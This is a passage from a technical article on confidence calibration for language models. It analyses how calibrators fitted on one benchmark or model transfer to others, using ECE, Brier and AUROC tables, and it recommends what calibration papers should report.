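For Llama, isotonic regression fitted on GSM8K lowered the ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, while fitting on GSMHard raised the ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. Ma and colleagues call this strongly asymmetric, but the two cases differ mainly in the ECE before calibration. The ECEs after transfer are similar, 0.413 and 0.355, and both are several times the ECE from fitting on the tested dataset itself.

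Base accuracy explains most of this. Nearly all scores are close to 1, so the uncalibrated ECE is about 1 − p_t, where p_t is accuracy on the tested dataset. The calibrator gives most answers a confidence near p_s, the accuracy on the dataset it was fitted to, so its error after transfer is roughly |p_s − p_t|. For Llama, this is 0.47 in both directions.

If the source was easier, p_s − p_t is always smaller than 1 − p_t, so transfer looks like an improvement however badly the calibrator fits. If the source was harder, transfer helps only when p_t is below (1 + p_s) / 2. For the calibrators fitted on GSMHard, accuracy on GSM8K was above this limit for both Llama (82%, with a limit of 67.5%) and Qwen (94%, with a limit of 85%). Isotonic regression made ECE worse for both models, but temperature scaling slightly improved Qwen's, so the rule is only approximate.

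Differences in accuracy cannot explain the results of transferring calibrators between models. Qwen and Llama differ by only 11 points in accuracy on GSM8K, yet Qwen's isotonic calibrator gave Llama an ECE of 0.624. The likely cause is a difference in how the two models' scores are distributed. Qwen's scores were so close to 1 that a slightly lower score was rare and suggested a wrong answer, whereas Llama's correct answers may often have such scores. If the calibrated confidence for Llama was too low throughout, it averaged only about 0.20.

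Temperature scaling did even worse. The best temperature on GSM8K was 3.90 for Qwen and 1.82 for Llama. Dividing Llama's logits by 3.90 spreads probability over its whole vocabulary, leaving almost none for the answer's tokens. The resulting ECE of 0.824 equals Llama's accuracy, as it would if every confidence were near zero. A similar collapse on GSMHard improves ECE from 0.622 to 0.304, because Llama is usually wrong there.

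### Twelve transfers among four benchmarks

Fedorova and colleagues tested all twelve transfers among MMLU, MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA and PopQA, always with Qwen3-8B as the model and the same form of P(True) as the score. The table gives Brier scores for histogram binning. The last row, which is not from the study, uses the published accuracies.

| Fitted on | Tested on MMLU (83% correct) | MMLU-Pro (75%) | TriviaQA (62%) | PopQA (21%) |
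|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.137 | 0.187 | 0.259 | 0.464 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.142 | 0.184 | 0.247 | 0.437 |
| TriviaQA | 0.195 | 0.255 | 0.209 | 0.242 |
| PopQA | 0.439 | 0.461 | 0.319 | 0.148 |
| No calibration | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Constant at the tested set's accuracy | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |

Calibrating and testing on the same benchmark lowered the average Brier score from 0.317 to 0.169. The twelve calibrators transferred from one benchmark to another averaged 0.304, an improvement about 9% as large. Five transfers, all to or from PopQA, gave worse scores than no calibration. Transfer between MMLU and MMLU-Pro raised the score by at most 0.005 compared with calibrating on the test benchmark itself.

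The accuracy gap again explains much of the deterioration. For MMLU-Pro to PopQA, the formula for a constant's Brier score, p_t(1 − p_t) + (p_s − p_t)², gives 0.46, and the measured score was 0.44. The formula comes within 0.1 of the measured score in all twelve cases. It most clearly underestimates the score for TriviaQA to MMLU-Pro, giving 0.20 when the measured score was 0.255, probably because the confidence scores changed meaning between free-text and multiple-choice questions.

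Fedorova and colleagues also graded the datasets differently. They compared option letters on the two exams but used exact match for TriviaQA and PopQA, so part of the apparent change in accuracy may come from the grading.

They also fitted calibrators that use more than the score. One kind corrects confidence within groups of questions on similar topics, and another within groups based on the model's written reasoning. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, reads the reasoning and answers ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or checks a step independently.

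| Calibrator | Average Brier score, same benchmark | Average Brier score, twelve transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning | 0.169 | 0.304 |
| Topic groups | 0.147 | 0.290 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.136 | 0.191 |

Reasoning groups kept about 70% of their improvement after transfer and beat the uncalibrated score in eleven of the twelve cases. A plausible reason is that a model's reasoning often shows when it lacks an obscure fact, whatever the benchmark, while source topics may not fit the new questions.

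Testing calibrators on the benchmark they were fitted on can therefore lead to choosing the wrong one for use elsewhere. On PopQA, topic groups had a better Brier score than reasoning groups (0.114 against 0.125). When Fedorova and colleagues applied the two PopQA calibrators to MMLU, topic groups did worse (0.432 against 0.240). Even reasoning groups averaged 0.191 across transfers, slightly worse than the 0.182 from always predicting the model's accuracy on each tested set. A few dozen labels from the target set could estimate that accuracy fairly well.

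### Why every Truth Anchoring transfer lowered ECE

Srey and colleagues report that Truth Anchoring, their small neural network, transfers better. The table gives ECE in points, then AUROC out of 100, averaged over ten confidence scores.

| Fitted on | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 9.6, 73 | 13.3, 69 | 26.0, 77 |
| SciQ | 12.6, 71 | 6.5, 70 | 16.7, 71 |
| PopQA | 20.6, 70 | 18.8, 64 | 13.8, 80 |
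| No calibration | 27.1, 70 | 33.1, 64 | 35.3, 77 |

All six transfers lowered ECE, by 13.9 points on average, while AUROC rose by only 0.2.

Differences in accuracy probably explain why transfer to and from PopQA was weaker. The accuracies inferred from Srey and colleagues' results with corrupted labels are about 46% on TriviaQA, 39% on SciQ and 20% on PopQA. By these estimates, TriviaQA and PopQA differ by 26 points, and the ECEs after transfer between them were 26.0 and 20.6. SciQ and PopQA differ by 19 points, with ECEs of 16.7 and 18.8. TriviaQA and SciQ differ by only 7 points, but the ECEs were about 13, so something besides accuracy must contribute there.

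The uncalibrated scores were also an easy baseline. On TriviaQA and SciQ, even the near-constant networks fitted with half their labels corrupted had a lower ECE than any transferred calibrator.

ECE alone can make a transferred calibrator look better than a local one. Srey and colleagues compared their method with CUE, which also uses text embeddings. On TriviaQA, CUE had an ECE of 15.8 and an AUROC of 76 when trained on TriviaQA, and an ECE of 4.7 and an AUROC of 66 when trained on SciQ. The transferred calibrator had the lower ECE but was much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

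### When a same-distribution test is enough

These accidents are the best argument for studying fitting methods with same-distribution tests. In a shifted test, a calibrator can score better than others because its error happens to move confidence closer to the target's accuracy, as when near-zero confidence improved Llama's ECE on GSMHard. Splitting the data into random halves removes the shift term from the inequality above, so differences between calibrators reflect bias, variance and the information each one uses.

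The test also suits some deployments. Suppose a company runs one fixed model with one prompt on a steady stream of invoices and has people grade a random sample each week. The calibration set then comes from the same distribution as the invoices the model processes, so the held-out figure is a fair estimate for the following week unless the model, the prompt or the invoices change.

People who calibrate a model on a benchmark rarely deploy it on questions from the same distribution. Real users don't ask questions sampled from TriviaQA, for example, so a result on a held-out half of that dataset doesn't show how well the calibrator will work in deployment. Wu and colleagues caution that the benefit of calibration depends on how well the validation set reflects deployment.

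Testing a calibrator on a different benchmark can overstate the loss a team would see in practice. A careful team would not fit a calibrator on exam questions that the model gets right 83% of the time and then use it on questions about obscure entities that the model gets right 21% of the time. The small losses between MMLU and MMLU-Pro may be closer to what such a team would see. But those two benchmarks share a format and the model's accuracy on them was similar, and a team without target labels cannot know whether its own shift is as mild.

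Relying on same-distribution tests is therefore harder to justify when a paper makes a claim about reliability than when it compares methods. A low held-out ECE is evidence that a calibrator fits this model on this dataset, but not that users can trust the model's confidence.

### What a paper should report

Each part of the error needs its own information, and much of it costs nothing extra to publish.

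| What to report | What a reader can work out from it |
|---|---|
| Source of the calibration set: dataset, split, dates, model and prompt | How close the test is to the fitting data, and to the reader's own use |
| Number of labels, and how many were wrong answers | How much of the error could be variance |
| Grader, with its error rates if known | Whether the calibrator predicts correctness or the grader's habits |
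| Accuracy on the calibration and test sets | The constant's Brier score, p(1 − p), and the likely damage from a change in accuracy |
| AUROC and Brier score beside ECE | Whether the score separates right from wrong answers, and whether it beats the constant |
| One shifted test | Whether the relation survives a change that is likely in use |

The studies in this section show why the items should be reported together. Ma and colleagues give accuracy and Brier scores but no AUROC, so readers cannot tell how well their scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Srey and colleagues' main tables give ECE and AUROC without accuracy, so readers must infer the base rates that seem to drive the transfer results. Wu and colleagues' calibration results would be easy to misread without the decision score, because ECE alone suggests near-complete success.

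A shifted test should change what is most likely to change in practice. That may be next month's questions or the next model version for a product, or a neighboring dataset with a different accuracy for a benchmark paper. The paper should report the error after transfer as well as the change from the uncalibrated score, because the change depends heavily on how bad that score was. It should also report the Brier scores of two constant predictions, one equal to the source's accuracy and one equal to the target's. Comparing the calibrator with the first shows whether it carried over anything besides the base rate. The second shows what a modest number of target labels might have achieved.

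The test can be small. With 50 labeled target answers, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 0.07, which is low enough to reveal a gap of 0.3 between mean confidence and accuracy, but not a gap of 0.05. Most of the failed transfers above had gaps closer to 0.3.

An invented report for a support chatbot would fit in a few lines:

- **Fitting:** Platt scaling on 300 random answers from March, 45 of them wrong, graded by two people.
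- **Held-out March answers (500):** accuracy 85%, ECE 0.03, AUROC 0.77, Brier score 0.108, compared with 0.128 for a constant at 85%.
- **June answers, after a model update (200):** accuracy 70%, ECE 0.15, AUROC 0.74, Brier score 0.205, compared with 0.210 for a constant at 70% and 0.233 for one at 85%.

The calibrator looks ready to use based on the March figures alone. In the June figures, it still ranks answers almost as well but is now overconfident, so new labels should go first toward correcting its overall confidence.
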